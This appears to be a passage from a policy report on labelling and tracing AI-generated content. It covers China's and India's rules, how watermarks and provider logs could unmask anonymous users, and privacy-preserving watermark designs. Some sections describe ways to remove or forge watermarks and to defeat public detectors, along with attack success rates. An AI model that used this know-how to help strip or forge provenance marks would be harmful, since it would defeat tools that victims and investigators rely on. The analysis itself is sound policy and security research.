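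The woman then posts the picture on Weibo, a social network, which has to check the metadata. If the hidden label shows that AI made the picture, Weibo must display a prominent notice saying so. If she posted a screenshot instead, the hidden label would be gone, but she would still have to declare that the picture was AI-generated. Weibo would then add a notice that it might be. If she declared nothing but Weibo spotted the visible label or other signs of AI, it would add a notice describing the picture as suspected AI content.

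In all three cases, Weibo must also write its name or code and its own number for the picture into the file. If someone removes the provider's label before posting, the picture can therefore get a new one, which leads to the account that posted it but not to the account that made it. The platform's label can also cover pictures from open-weight models, which may never have had a provider's mark. But a picture gets no notice or number if the user does not declare it as AI-generated and the platform does not detect it.

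The file keeps only one hidden label, and each platform replaces the previous platform's details with its own. If someone downloaded the picture from Weibo and posted it on the video site Bilibili, the label would name Doubao and Bilibili but not Weibo. In an article translated in Geopolitechs' *CAC Tech Bureau Head on China’s AI-Generated Content Labeling Rules*, Yu Yonghe, who heads the CAC's network technology bureau, explained that recording every platform would make the whole route traceable, but storing and processing the records would cost the platforms too much.

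Cost also explains why the rules encourage watermarks but don't require them. Metadata is therefore the only means of tracing they require. This metadata is easier to forge than a C2PA record because signing it is optional. Anyone could enter another company's code and a made-up number in an unsigned label, so investigators can't rely on the label until that company has found the number in its records.

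### How a number becomes a name

Anyone can read the hidden label with software that displays metadata. An investigator needs the provider's records to link the number to a person, and several rules help ensure that those records exist.

The number comes from the Labelling Measures and the standard, but the logs and the identity check come from an older regulation, the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Provisions on the In-depth Synthesis Management of Internet Information Services* (2022). Article 16 requires providers to keep logs, and Article 9 requires them to verify their users' real identities, for example through a phone number or identity card number. China's Cybersecurity Law separately requires real-identity checks on platforms where people publish information, so the platform's number can also be traced to a person.

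Neither the Measures nor the older regulation expressly requires a provider to store each content number with the account that received the item. But a provider that numbers its outputs, keeps logs and verifies its users already has nearly everything it needs to link an output to the account that received it.

Under Article 9 of the Measures, a provider may leave off the visible label at a user's request if the user agreement makes the user responsible for labelling. The provider must then keep logs for at least six months, including information about who received the item, and the hidden label stays in the file. An illustrator who asks for a book cover picture without the visible label is therefore more certain to leave a record with the provider than someone who accepts the label.

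Article 12 requires companies to share more label information to help prevent and combat crime, but it doesn't specify who may request the information or who must approve requests.

Chinese police could find AI users before any of these labels were compulsory. On 10 March 2025, a person identified only as Xu used an app's AI feature to write a false story about a celebrity gambling away a fortune, and spread it on several platforms. Four days later, the Ministry of Public Security announced that it had traced the story to Xu, who received eight days of administrative detention. Compulsory numbers would probably help most when people have downloaded and reposted an item so often that nobody can find the original post.

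### What the first months of enforcement produced

According to official figures Yu published in February 2026, Doubao, DeepSeek and other major providers labelled more than 150 billion items in the first four months, or over a billion a day. They also gave users more than a billion files containing labels. Major platforms, including Weibo and the video app Douyin, put notices on more than 220 million items. Nobody can calculate the platforms' success rate from these figures, because people post only some of what they generate and unlabelled posts are hard to count. The figures also don't measure how often a label led to a person.

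*Labelling AI-Generated Content in China* (2026), an Oxford China Policy Lab study by Zilan Qian, covers nearly ten months of enforcement and describes much weaker results on the platforms. One CAC campaign removed 960,000 problematic items in two months, not all of them AI content, while people in China upload more than 130 million videos a day. In early June 2026, Qian still found many obviously AI-generated videos without notices on WeChat and Rednote.

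Rednote (Xiaohongshu), a social network, has nonetheless gone further than the government requires. From January to April it dealt with more than a million cases of AI misconduct, including over 800,000 accounts run by AI and nearly 150,000 fake posts. Qian attributes this effort to the company's business interests, since automated accounts undermine the human contact that attracts users. A platform that earns money from traffic alone may have less reason to look for AI content.

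It is unclear how hard platforms must look for AI content. Qian describes a duty to detect it, but Yu wrote that detection is not mandatory. The text of the Measures fits Yu's account better, because platforms must check metadata but have to label suspected content only if they detect signs of AI. Qian also found no binding standard for how much they should detect.

People can also avoid the labels. Shops on the Taobao marketplace sell label removal, although the Measures prohibit malicious removal and tools that help with it. Dreamina, an image and video generator from ByteDance, leaves the visible label off for paying customers. ByteDance's overseas video service, Seedance 2.0, doesn't have to follow the Chinese rules and leaves the visible label off by default, but people in China can reach it through a VPN.

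Platforms also mistakenly label human work as AI-generated. Writers complain that Rednote and Weibo have flagged their work as AI, and some artists now livestream themselves drawing to prove that they made their pictures. Detection is especially unreliable for photographs with small AI edits. Qian cites commercial detectors that scored 91% on fully generated images but only 55% on real images with AI edits in one part. Because the platform writes its label into the file, a wrong label can stay with the picture when it is shared elsewhere. The Measures contain no procedure for contesting a label, so creators must rely on the platforms' general complaint channels.

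The CAC mainly pursues providers and platforms, while the police pursue people who use AI to spread false information. Yu promised more inspections, and strict action against platforms that repeatedly refuse to fix problems.

### What India's 2026 amendment requires

India amended its Information Technology Rules on 10 February 2026 and gave companies ten days to comply. The new provisions apply to "synthetically generated information". Vikaspedia's *Information Technology (Intermediary Guidelines and Digital Media Ethics Code) Amendment Rules, 2026*, a page on an Indian government portal, defines this as computer-created or computer-altered sound or images that appear real and could pass for a real person or event. The definition covers a cloned voice but excludes obvious cartoons, plain text and routine edits such as colour correction.

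India's rules apply to intermediaries, the legal term for services that host or transmit other people's content. An intermediary whose service can help people make or spread synthetic material must prominently label such material when it is lawful. As far as technically feasible, it must also embed "permanent metadata or other appropriate technical provenance mechanisms", including a unique identifier. The identifier's purpose is to "identify the computer resource of the intermediary", according to Rule 3(3) as quoted in WITNESS's *India’s Synthetic Media Rules Build Enforcement on the Wrong Foundation* (2026).

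It isn't clear whose computer that will be. The identifier will point to the provider, as in China, if an image generator counts as an intermediary, but to the network where someone posted the item if only social networks count. *SFLC Initial Comments on 2026 SGI Rules*, from the Indian digital rights group SFLC.in, treats AI tools as covered and objects that this stretches the meaning of "intermediary". WITNESS thinks the wording could cover AI developers, but expects the duty to fall on platforms in practice.

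The rules don't name a technical standard either, so one company's software may not be able to read another's identifier. They also don't require a signature that would show whether someone had changed the metadata.

Rule 4(1A) gives large social networks extra duties before a post appears. If a comedian in Pune uploads an AI-generated video of a minister singing, the network must ask whether the video is synthetic and check the answer with automated tools or other technical measures. If either the answer or the check shows that it is, the network must label it. A network that knowingly allows unlawful synthetic content, or fails to act on it, risks losing its "safe harbour", the legal protection against liability for what its users post.

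The amendment also shortened the deadlines for removing content. A platform now has three hours to act on a court order or a reasoned notice from an authorised official, down from 36. It has two hours to act on a complaint about nudity, sexual acts or impersonation, including digitally altered images. It must act on some other complaints about unlawful content within 36 hours and settle ordinary grievances within seven days. Outlook India's *AI, Anonymity and Accountability* points out that the three-hour limit applies to all unlawful content, whether or not AI made it.

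### The dispute over naming users

India's amendment does not require real-name registration, so tracing a video to a person depends on what the platform knows about the account. If the platform suspends an account, it must preserve the evidence, which can include logs. According to the law firm Shardul Amarchand Mangaldas' *Information Technology (Intermediary Guidelines and Digital Media Ethics Code) Amendment Rules, 2026* (2026), if a user breaks the rules on synthetic content, the platform may also disclose their identity to a complainant who is a victim or acts for one, and must report the user to law enforcement if the conduct is a reportable offence.

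The words "in accordance with applicable law" qualify the disclosure clause, and its effect depends largely on how courts and platforms read them. Vikaspedia says disclosure happens where the law requires it and with due process. On that reading, the clause mostly warns users about what could already happen to them under other laws. WITNESS reads the clause as allowing platforms to give the user's name directly to a private complainant. It objects that the user gets no advance notice or chance to contest the disclosure, and that the rules set no clear test for whether the complainant is really a victim.

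Prateek Waghre of the Tech Global Institute, a policy organisation, asked in Outlook India whether a complaint about satire of a politician could trigger disclosure, and noted that the clause doesn't seem to require a court order. In the case of the comedian's video, the minister could claim to be a victim of impersonation even if the video carried the correct label. A court might well reject that claim, but a platform that decided for itself could reveal the comedian's name before a court ruled.

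Other Indian critics share this concern. The Internet Freedom Foundation, a digital rights group, called the disclosure clause a "troubling addition". SFLC.in warns that sharing users' details without a set procedure could lead platforms to link accounts to identity documents and build a register of users. The clause was not in the draft that the government published in October 2025, so the public had no chance to comment on it.

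WITNESS criticizes the identifier for tracing an item to a platform without recording what AI did to it. If a human rights group used an AI tool to alter footage, viewers might learn which company's system was involved but not what it had changed. The rules also prohibit removing the metadata without limiting the personal information it can contain. WITNESS argues that if the metadata identified someone, there would be no lawful way to redact it.

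SFLC.in also objects that permanent metadata is technically impossible and that the short deadlines leave no time for human review. The first objection is the weaker one, because the metadata duty applies only as far as is technically feasible, a limit SFLC.in welcomes. The three-hour deadline may be long enough to remove a clearly illegal video, but a moderator deciding whether the comedian's video is satire or unlawful impersonation may need to consult a lawyer.

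The government says it made the amendment to address deepfakes, misinformation, privacy violations and threats to national integrity. Officials reportedly shortened the deadlines after people complained that platforms were too slow to stop harmful content from spreading. According to Sabrang India, the government has also argued that platforms have the technical ability to act within minutes, and that its own requests account for a small share of removals.

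These are good reasons for removing some content quickly, and WITNESS agrees that intimate images and child abuse material need swift action. They are much weaker reasons for giving a complainant the poster's name, because a platform can remove a video without revealing who posted it.

The Indian government responded to criticism of its draft by removing text from the scope of the rules, excluding routine edits and dropping a requirement for visible labels to cover 10% of the content. But on 30 March 2026 it published a draft of further amendments, which it described as clarifications. The Global Network Initiative's *GNI Statement on India's Draft IT Amendment Rules 2026* warned that they could weaken privacy and due process.

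### How the designs differ from those of the EU and California

China and India give platforms a larger role than the EU and California do, and make it easier to hold the person who posted an item responsible. The EU and California put most duties on AI providers and restrict how detection tools may handle information about people.

| | China | India | EU | California |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must act | providers, app stores, platforms and users | platforms, possibly providers, and users of large networks | providers | providers; large platforms from 2027 |
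| What the mark identifies | provider, item and latest platform | intermediary's system, with a unique identifier | AI origin; in practice also the provider, for Code signatories | provider and system, with time and a unique identifier |
| Who can read it | anyone who can view metadata | unclear, as there is no common standard | the public, though signatories may limit text detectors to experts | the public, through a free tool |
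| What links it to a person | compulsory identity checks and logs | platform's account records | provider's account records, if it keeps them | provider's account records, if it keeps them |
| How someone can contest it | general complaint channels | general grievance process, with no notice before disclosure | data protection rights, but no special procedure | no special procedure |

China and California differ less in the marks they require than in their rules on identifying users. California's compulsory mark holds more detail than China's, and both contain a unique identifier. But China requires providers to verify who their users are, while California limits the personal information providers may demand. An image generator in California could therefore number its pictures as Doubao does, but without knowing its users' names.

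California's rules will become more like China's in January 2027, when its large platforms must start reading and keeping marks. But they won't have to ask users whether a picture is AI-generated, look for signs of AI in unmarked files, or add their own number. If someone removes the provider's mark before posting a picture, a copy downloaded from a Californian platform may contain nothing that can be traced to anyone. A copy from a Chinese platform that recognised the picture as AI-generated should contain a new number, which the platform can match to the account that posted it.

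## Would provider identifiers make it easier for states to unmask people?

A mark that names only the provider could help a state find an anonymous writer, as the printer's imprint on a leaflet once could. Suppose a teacher uses a chatbot to translate her 600-word article accusing a minister of taking bribes, then publishes it anonymously. The police run the article through the detectors available to them and learn which company's system produced the text. They order that company to search its records, and it finds the conversation. The account is linked to a phone number and a bank card, and the bank has the teacher's name.

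Authorities have already obtained chatbot records and account holders' names in real cases. No published case appears to have started from a mark.

### From the mark to the company

Police can get access to text detectors that are closed to the public, both under the EU Code and in Anthropic's private preview. The teacher's article is about 800 tokens, and Nemecek and colleagues detected more than half of marked passages of about 400 tokens. If she had asked the chatbot only to correct her own draft, it would mostly have copied her words, which probably leaves too little choice of words for a strong watermark.

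Police can also tolerate more detector errors than a newspaper, which would publish a mistake if it trusted a false hit. Police who follow a false hit send an order to the wrong company, which searches its records and finds nothing. At this stage they need only a lead, and they can look for proof later.

### From the company to the account

A 2025 US search warrant shows that a company can trace a text to an account even when the text carries no identifying mark. The legal scholar Pfefferkorn (2025) explains in *Eight (or so) Questions to Ask about the ChatGPT Warrant* that Homeland Security Investigations, a federal agency, was looking for the administrator of several dark-web sites carrying child abuse material. The suspect told an undercover agent about using ChatGPT and shared some prompts and answers. Gizmodo noted that the prompts seemed unrelated to the alleged crimes.

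The warrant required OpenAI to identify the account used to enter one particular prompt and receive two long, distinctive answers. It also covered other conversations, names, addresses and payment data. OpenAI sent back a spreadsheet, whose contents are not public. Forbes called this the first known federal search warrant for OpenAI's user data.

The investigators didn't need a provider identifier to know which company to ask, because the suspect had named it. The text of the answers was then enough to identify the account. A long AI answer is close to unique because the model makes hundreds of random choices in writing it, and the teacher's translation would be close to unique for the same reason.

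A short text may match many users' prompts. If one in a million of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users, the figure Pfefferkorn gave at the time, asked for much the same protest slogan, that would be 800 people. She calls a demand to identify all of them a "reverse prompt warrant", because police start with the words and ask who typed them. Google has faced similar demands over searches for years. Bloomberg Government's *Google’s Secret Warrant Fight Over DOJ Pipe Bomb Probe Revealed* (2026) describes a 2023 warrant for the identities of hundreds of people who had looked up the Democratic and Republican headquarters before someone planted pipe bombs there in January 2021. Google had cooperated with earlier warrants in the investigation but fought this one as "grossly overbroad".

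US law on these searches is unsettled. On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled in *United States v. Chatrie* that police conduct a search when they obtain someone's phone location records from Google, even if the records cover only a couple of hours. That case concerned a geofence warrant, which asks for everyone who was near a place at a given time. *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (UNC School of Government, 2026) explains that the justices left open whether the warrant was valid, and that the ruling may also affect warrants for search terms.

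For now, OpenAI's policy (2026) requires a government request to "unambiguously identify the user account(s) at issue". A demand to identify all 800 slogan writers would not meet that requirement. But Pfefferkorn (2026) points out in *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models* that if OpenAI could find one account from a prompt, it can presumably list several.

None of this works if the company no longer has the conversation. *Government Demands of Artificial Intelligence* (Abdalla, 2026) reports, from a discussion among companies and civil society groups, that disclosure depends on what a company retains and whether it can link the data to a user. Companies don't fully control either. During OpenAI's lawsuit with The New York Times, a court ordered the company to keep consumer ChatGPT content indefinitely. That obligation ended on 26 September 2025, according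 to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025). US authorities can also ask a company to preserve a user's data for 90 days, renewable for another 90, while they seek a warrant.

### From the account to the person

Under OpenAI's policy, US authorities need a warrant to get prompts and outputs, but a subpoena is enough to get "non-content" data such as a name, an email address or payment details. Some subpoenas don't need a judge's approval.

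A case involving an ordinary Google account shows how little protection users can have. PPC Land reported that in April 2025 the US immigration agency ICE sent Google an administrative subpoena for the data of Amandla Thomas-Johnson, a doctoral student who had briefly attended a pro-Palestinian protest at Cornell University. According to EFF, a US digital rights group, Google handed over the student's name, address and IP address in May. Google did not warn the student first, although its policy promises a warning and no court had forbidden one. US authorities have also sent platforms administrative subpoenas seeking details of anonymous users who had criticised the government. In one of those cases, Google did warn the user, who found a lawyer and asked a court to cancel the demand.

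Adding an account identifier to a mark could weaken the legal protection against unmasking. With a provider-only mark, the company has to search people's conversations to find the teacher, so US police would probably need a warrant. If the mark also contained an account identifier, police could name the account and ask only for its owner's details, and a subpoena, which is easier to get, may be enough for that. California's compulsory identifier for AI pictures could have the same effect if a provider stores it with the account.

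Finding an account may still not reveal who used it. China's identity rules make it very likely that an account can be linked to a real name, but elsewhere someone may use a free account with an invented name and hide their internet address. Requests from another country can also take longer. OpenAI's Irish company provides ChatGPT to users in the European Economic Area, and police from other countries normally have to go through government channels to obtain those users' data, though OpenAI's policy allows direct disclosure in some cases.

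### Has a mark led police to anyone?

Demands for chatbot records are rising fast from a low base. OpenAI received 71 government requests in the second half of 2024, and OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 794 for the first half of 2026.

| Requests to OpenAI | Non-content | Content | Emergency |
|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 57 | 13 | 1 |
| July–December 2025 | 224 | 75 | 10 |
| January–June 2026 | 620 | 146 | 28 |

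In the second half of 2025, OpenAI disclosed data in response to 146 of the non-content requests and 62 of the content requests. Anthropic received 22 requests of these kinds in the same period and provided data for nine. The counts exclude US national security demands, which companies report separately in broad ranges. They also don't show how many requests began with an anonymous text or picture, but OpenAI's rule about naming the account suggests that most didn't.

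The individual cases that have become public can all be explained without provider identifiers. In January 2026, the FBI obtained the Grok prompts behind about 200 sexual videos of a woman who closely resembled the wife of a harassment victim, according to Court Watch. The FBI already knew whose account it wanted. In April, South Korean police arrested a man over an AI picture of an escaped wolf that had sent searchers to the wrong place. Koh and Kwon's *South Korea police arrest man for posting AI photo of runaway wolf* reports that police identified him from security camera footage and records of his AI use, but doesn't say whether those records came from a company or his own device.

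Another South Korean used AI to make fake police videos that drew more than 30 million views. The Asia Business Daily's *Not a Police Bodycam?* reports that police arrested him even though he had removed the AI watermarks. Chat records also reach court without the provider's help. A Washington Post review found a dozen court cases in two years that cited chatbot transcripts, many of them recovered from users' own devices (*Your boss, tech companies and police can read your chatbot conversations*, Daily Herald).

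Authorities use AI records to investigate people, and US agencies have used account data to identify protesters and critics. But the use of an AI mark to find a dissident is still a fear rather than a documented practice. Aremu and colleagues say they established a capability and observed no misuse. The best-documented uses of marks so far are by journalists and fact-checkers, and the picture The Intercept examined came from a government.

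But that record offers little reassurance, because courts often seal warrants, including the one for the Grok prompts, and the text watermarks in Claude and ChatGPT are only months old.

### What does a mark add if the company keeps logs?

Aremu and colleagues argue that even if providers already log every request, watermarks add to their power to trace people, because a watermark travels with the text while the logs stay with the provider. This argument is convincing for account-level keys, because an authority that holds the keys can trace text to an account without the provider.

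The argument that identifiers make it easier for states to unmask people is weaker when all of a provider's customers share the same mark, because the mark leads police only to the company, and they still need its logs to identify the user. A handful of companies serve most chatbot users, so a determined government could send the teacher's article to each of them without using a detector to find the right one.

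The shared mark does give police a reason to think that a searchable record exists. If the teacher had translated the article herself, no AI company would have a copy of it. A detector hit suggests that one company may have a record of the text, the time and the account. It also gives police something to show a judge who asks why they want to search that company's records. Where judges don't ask, the mark just means police can write to fewer companies. In either case, the teacher would benefit more if the company deleted its logs than if it removed its mark.

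### Printer dots, location records and real names

The longer-term worry is function creep, in which a system built for one purpose comes to serve others. Many colour laser printers put a pattern of tiny yellow dots on every page, which manufacturers introduced to help governments trace counterfeit money. In 2005 EFF decoded the dots of a Xerox model and found that they recorded the date and time of printing and the printer's serial number. Sales records can connect a serial number to a buyer, so the dots are more like an account identifier than a mark that identifies only the provider.

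In 2017 the news site The Intercept published a scan of a classified report that Reality Winner, a US intelligence contractor, had printed and mailed to it. Outsiders read the dots in the scan and worked out when the page was printed. The FBI's affidavit doesn't show that the dots led investigators to Winner, though people often say they did. It describes an audit that found that six people had printed the report, and that only Winner had been in email contact with the news site from a work computer. Still, the dots could have exposed a source, a use far removed from catching counterfeiters.

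Google's location records are stronger evidence of function creep, and they are more like a chatbot's logs. Google stored records of people's movements for its own services. According to Pfefferkorn, once Google began complying with geofence warrants, these warrants grew to more than a quarter of all the US warrants it received. Google eventually moved the data onto users' devices so that it had nothing to hand over.

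From 2007, South Korea required its larger websites to verify people's identities before letting them post, which meant accounts could be traced to people. The rule was meant to curb abusive comments. In 2009 the government extended it to sites with more than 100,000 daily visitors, and YouTube switched off uploads and comments on its Korean version to avoid complying. In 2011 hackers stole the details of about 35 million users of the sites Nate and Cyworld.

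South Korea's Constitutional Court unanimously struck the rule down in August 2012. It saw no clear fall in unlawful posts, noted that users had moved to foreign sites, and reasoned that police could trace offenders in other ways, such as by IP address. A separate real-name rule for election periods lasted until 2021. The rule struck down in 2012 went much further than any provider mark does. Before the court reversed it, the stored identities had been available to both police and thieves for years.

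### How far the law protects anonymous speech

The broadest international standard comes from a nonbinding 2015 report to the UN Human Rights Council by David Kaye, then the UN's special rapporteur on freedom of expression. Kaye argued that encryption and anonymity give people the privacy they need to hold and share opinions, so states may restrict them only through law, for a legitimate aim, and by means that are necessary and proportionate. He also advised states not to make identification a condition of using online services. A duty to name the provider in AI-generated pictures could plausibly meet his test for restrictions, but a duty to verify every user's identity would go against his advice.

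The leading US case on anonymous speech is *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995). In 1988 Margaret McIntyre handed out leaflets in Ohio opposing a school tax, some of them signed only "Concerned Parents and Tax Payers", and the state's election commission fined her $100 for omitting a name and address. The Supreme Court struck down the fine, seven to two. It called anonymity "a shield from the tyranny of the majority" and said that Ohio could punish fraud and libel directly without making every pamphleteer sign.

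McIntyre had written the leaflet on a home computer and paid a printer for extra copies. The Court ruled on whether the state could require the author's name on the leaflet. It didn't decide when police may ask a printer who the customer was, which is closer to demanding an AI company's logs.

The European Court of Human Rights ruled on such a demand in *Standard Verlagsgesellschaft v. Austria (no. 3)* (2021). Politicians and a party in Austria wanted to sue people who had insulted them in comments on the website of the newspaper Der Standard, and Austrian courts ordered the publisher to hand over the commenters' details. The European court found a violation of freedom of expression because the Austrian courts had not weighed the commenters' anonymity against the claimants' interests. It accepted that a court could order disclosure after weighing the two.

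A chatbot user depends on the AI company to fight for them through every court, as the newspaper was willing to do for the commenters, or to warn them early enough to act. OpenAI promises to notify users before it discloses their data to a government, unless the law prohibits notice or there are exceptional circumstances such as an emergency. A secret warrant can prevent any challenge until after the company has supplied the user's name.

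### People who need a name

Anonymity has never been absolute, and the European Court of Human Rights has ruled against a state for protecting it too strongly. In 1999, someone posted a sexual advertisement on a dating site in the name of a 12-year-old Finnish boy, with a link to his picture. The internet provider refused to identify the poster, and the Finnish courts found that they had no power to make it do so. In *K.U. v. Finland* (2008), the European court held that Finland had failed to protect the boy's private life.

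AI has made that kind of abuse much easier. In May 2026 US authorities arrested two men under the Take It Down Act, which makes it a crime to publish sexual deepfakes of people without their consent. Prosecutors say that one published at least 240 albums of female politicians, musicians and singers, and that the other's victims included women who weren't public figures and had recently left high school (Fortune, 2026). Knowing that a picture is fake doesn't protect these women. They need someone to stop the person making the pictures, just as a pensioner who has sent savings to a scammer using a cloned voice needs someone to stop the scammer.

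According to Tech Newsday's *FBI arrests two men in major crackdown on AI deepfake porn* (2026), investigators apparently found the two men through account records, IP addresses, social media activity and public information. A provider's mark would matter more against someone who posted from a throwaway account but paid for the image generator with a bank card, because the generator's records might be the only way to find them. Victims who sue can also seek those records themselves. OpenAI (2026) accepts civil demands for user data and says it will notify the user first where legally possible and appropriate, which would give the user a chance to object before the victim gets a name.

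## Can outputs be traced without giving up anonymity?

An AI output can identify its provider without exposing the person who requested it, and several designs protect that person further. Some hide the person's identity from strangers but not from the provider, while others hide it from both. If a provider can't find out who requested an output, police can't force it to tell them, but the victim of a deepfake can't get a name from it either.

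### Sharing and changing keys

The simplest protection is for a provider to use one watermark key for all its customers. In experiments by Aremu and colleagues, observers could only guess which account had produced an output when the key was shared. But the provider can then no longer use the watermark to tell that forty scam letters came from the same account, and would have to search its logs instead.

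Group keys are a compromise, since they trace a text to a group of customers but not to an individual. Suppose a provider divides a million customers into 1,000 groups of 1,000. A match leaves 1,000 candidates, which is probably enough to protect the writer from a curious stranger. But if an investigator knows something about the writer that fits only one customer in 500, about two candidates remain.

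A provider can also replace its keys regularly, so that an account's texts from March and April no longer match. Aremu and colleagues point out that this works only if the observer can't get the mappings between old and new keys. Someone who has the mappings can look up which March and April keys belonged to the same account and keep following it. Aremu and colleagues have not tested key rotation or group keys.

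Rotation can make group keys less protective. Suppose the provider reshuffles its million customers among 1,000 groups every month, and an anonymous blogger posts in both March and April. Someone with both months' membership lists can look for customers who were in the group matching the post each month. Only about one customer besides the blogger would fit by chance, and a post in May would almost certainly rule that person out. If the groups had stayed the same, all 1,000 members would still be candidates.

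The provider therefore has to destroy the old lists. It can keep the old keys, which would still show that its system wrote a text but would no longer identify anyone. But each extra key it checks adds false matches, as each extra detector does.

### Checking a text without showing it to the provider

Even with a single shared key, a detector can expose the people who use it. For example, a hospital that wants to know whether a chatbot wrote a confidential report normally has to send the report to the chatbot's provider. *VOW* (Luan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to check a text without revealing it.

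Their watermark favours "green" tokens over "red" ones, much as KGW does, and a token's colour depends on a secret key and the two tokens before it. To check the report, the hospital's software turns each sequence of three tokens into a number x and disguises it by raising it to a random power r. The provider raises the result to a secret power k and sends back x^(rk). The software removes r to get x^k, which determines the colour. This hides x from the provider and k from the hospital, because the kind of arithmetic used makes it infeasible to work out the power from the result.

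The provider also has to prove that it used the key it publicly committed to, so it can't disown a text by giving false answers, though it can refuse to answer. The hospital counts the green tokens on its own computer. The provider learns only how many sequences the hospital checked, though it may also see which account sent the request and when.

At a nominal false-positive rate of one in 100,000, the detector caught 99.4% of marked 200-token texts and wrongly flagged six of a million unmarked ones. These results are much better than those for SynthID-Text, partly because VOW favours green tokens instead of preserving each word's probability. Favouring those tokens also lowered the test model's scores, from 81.1% to 78.0% on a set of school maths problems and from 54.9% to 50.0% on programming tasks. Paraphrasing weakened the watermark considerably, and someone could use the detector's results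 to write a text that is wrongly attributed to the provider.

*PVMark* (2025) lets a provider prove that a detection result is correct without revealing its key. But Luan and colleagues note that the proof treats the text as public, so the method would suit a dispute over a published article better than a check on a medical report.

### Detectors that anyone can run

A detector that ran on readers' own devices would hide their checks from the provider, but it would also give forgers the key. *Could LLM Watermark Detection be Public?* (Milis, Sander et al., 2026) proposes watermarking each token with one of two keys, chosen at random. The provider releases a detector for one key and keeps the other secret. An untouched text should show about the same amount of evidence for both keys, so a large difference suggests that someone has used the public detector to forge or remove the watermark.

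Whether this is safe depends on how much the public detector reveals. When it gave only a yes or no, forgery rarely succeeded, at about the rate expected by chance. Removing the watermark became somewhat easier, but ordinary paraphrasing already removes most watermarks. A detector that showed a score for every token helped forgers far more. Comparing the two keys caught most of their attempts, but attackers who anticipated this check still succeeded up to 45% of the time.

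This matters for privacy because software that runs on a reader's device has to contain the public key, and anyone can extract the token scores. A yes-or-no service run by the provider is safer against forgery, but readers have to send it their texts. Either way, the public half is a weaker watermark, because a key that influences only half of the tokens produces a z-score about half as high. The detector then needs roughly four times as much text for the same confidence.

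A hidden digital signature would avoid the forgery problem, because anyone could check it but only the provider could create it. *Security, Privacy, and Provenance for Generative AI*, a dissertation from the University of California, Berkeley, presents the first watermark for language models that is publicly detectable and unforgeable. Public keys could also reduce the need for logs. *Ideal Attribution and Faithful Watermarks for Language Models* (2025) explains that the key is fixed by the provider before anyone types a prompt, so the provider can recognise its outputs later without storing users' conversations.

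These signatures aren't yet practical for text because they take up too much of it. Luan and colleagues tested a scheme that needs about 1,000 tokens. It detected 97.4% of marked texts of that length, but with the watermark on, the model solved only 1.4% of the maths problems and none of the programming tasks. For images, the Berkeley dissertation shows that a watermark can in principle be publicly detectable and also survive editing, but one necessary component can't be built with current machine learning.

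### Detectors limited to a topic

Public detectors protect the people who check texts, but they can expose writers' use of AI. Huang, Raffel and colleagues (2026), in *Attribute-based Undetectable Watermarking for Generative AI Models*, warn that strangers could scan someone's posts to learn which subjects they rely on AI for, and use that for phishing. They propose detection keys that work only on certain kinds of output. For example, a medical regulator could get a key that detects the watermark only in texts about medicine.

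In their scheme, a classifier assigns each output one or more topics, and the provider uses a master key to generate a different watermark for each combination of topics. The regulator's key lets it calculate only the watermarks for outputs whose topics include medicine. A watermarked text about sport should look the same to the regulator as an unmarked one.

The researchers built a prototype with five topics. Each key detected 86% to 98% of the texts on its own topic, but also flagged 14% to 33% of the texts on each of the other topics. The researchers attribute these extra hits to the detector's ordinary false positives, so the hits reveal little about the other texts. But these extra hits also make the prototype too unreliable to use as evidence. If the medical key checked equal numbers of marked texts on all five topics, fewer than half of its hits would be medical texts. The prototype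 also leaves the first 100 tokens unmarked and takes nearly twice as long to write a 400-token text.

If the method worked reliably, police with a key for one fraud case could not use it to look for AI-written political leaflets, but they would also miss the same fraudster's letters on other subjects. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't prevent misuse of a key within its permitted topics. The provider's master key still detects everything, so the method offers no protection against the provider or a government that can compel the provider to help.

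### Hiding an account number from strangers

To trace individual customers, a provider could hide an encrypted account number in each picture. But cropping or compressing the picture changes some of the hidden bits, and with ordinary encryption this can make the whole number unreadable. *Confidential Error-Correcting Codes* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) combines encryption with codes that can repair such damage.

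For each picture, the software picks a random number and uses it with the secret key to calculate a mask, which is a string of random-looking bits. It then adds enough redundancy to the account number for the number to survive editing, and covers the result with the mask. The picture also carries the random number, so the provider can recalculate the mask and remove it.

Two pictures from the same account therefore carry different patterns, and nobody without the key can use the watermark to link them. An earlier scheme, Gaussian Shading, always produces the same pattern from the same message, so a stranger could link an account's pictures even without being able to read its number. In tests with the image generator Stable Diffusion 2.1, the provider's detector recognised the new watermark more accurately than three earlier ones after each of 56 kinds of image damage, with a false-positive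 rate below one in 100,000.

*KeyBound* (2026) describes a watermark for speech that anyone can detect, but only someone with the key can read the message embedded in it. A person who receives a suspicious voice message could learn that it was synthetic without learning whose account made it.

Encrypting the message in a watermark makes it harder for journalists and other outsiders to trace a picture, but the provider can still trace it. For someone who fears the police, an encrypted account number is still worse than a watermark shared by all customers, because a court can order the provider to decrypt it.

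### Signing a photograph anonymously

Photographers who use Content Credentials have a similar problem, because the certificate behind a signature can identify the signer even if the file contains no name. The C2PA standard requires X.509 certificates, which their issuer can always recognise. Paquin compares four ways to protect the signer, based on what the standard supported in March 2026.

| Design | Can people who check the files link them? | Can the issuer recognise the signer? | Did the standard allow it? |
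|---|---|---|---|
| Pseudonymous certificate | yes | there is no outside issuer | yes |
| One-use certificates | no | yes | yes |
| BBS signatures | no | no | no |
| Zero-knowledge proof | no | no | only for the original signature |

A signer can create a pseudonymous certificate without involving an outside authority. This would suit an artist like Banksy, who wants people to recognise new work as genuine without learning the artist's legal name. But the certificate can't prove that a photographer belongs to a news agency, and anyone who connects one picture to the photographer can also connect every other picture signed with the same certificate.

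One-use certificates give each picture its own certificate, so pictures from the same source can't be linked by a shared certificate. Google uses them for C2PA signatures on its Pixel 10 phones. But the issuer can recognise each certificate it issued, so someone with access to its records could still link the pictures.

BBS signatures would hide the signer from the issuer too. A news agency would sign a digital credential that lists facts about a photographer, such as their name and employer. For each picture, the photographer's software would produce a fresh proof that the agency had signed the credential, and disclose only the employer. Even the agency couldn't tell from the proof which of its photographers made it. The IETF, an internet standards body, is standardising BBS, but C2PA would have to change its specification to allow it.

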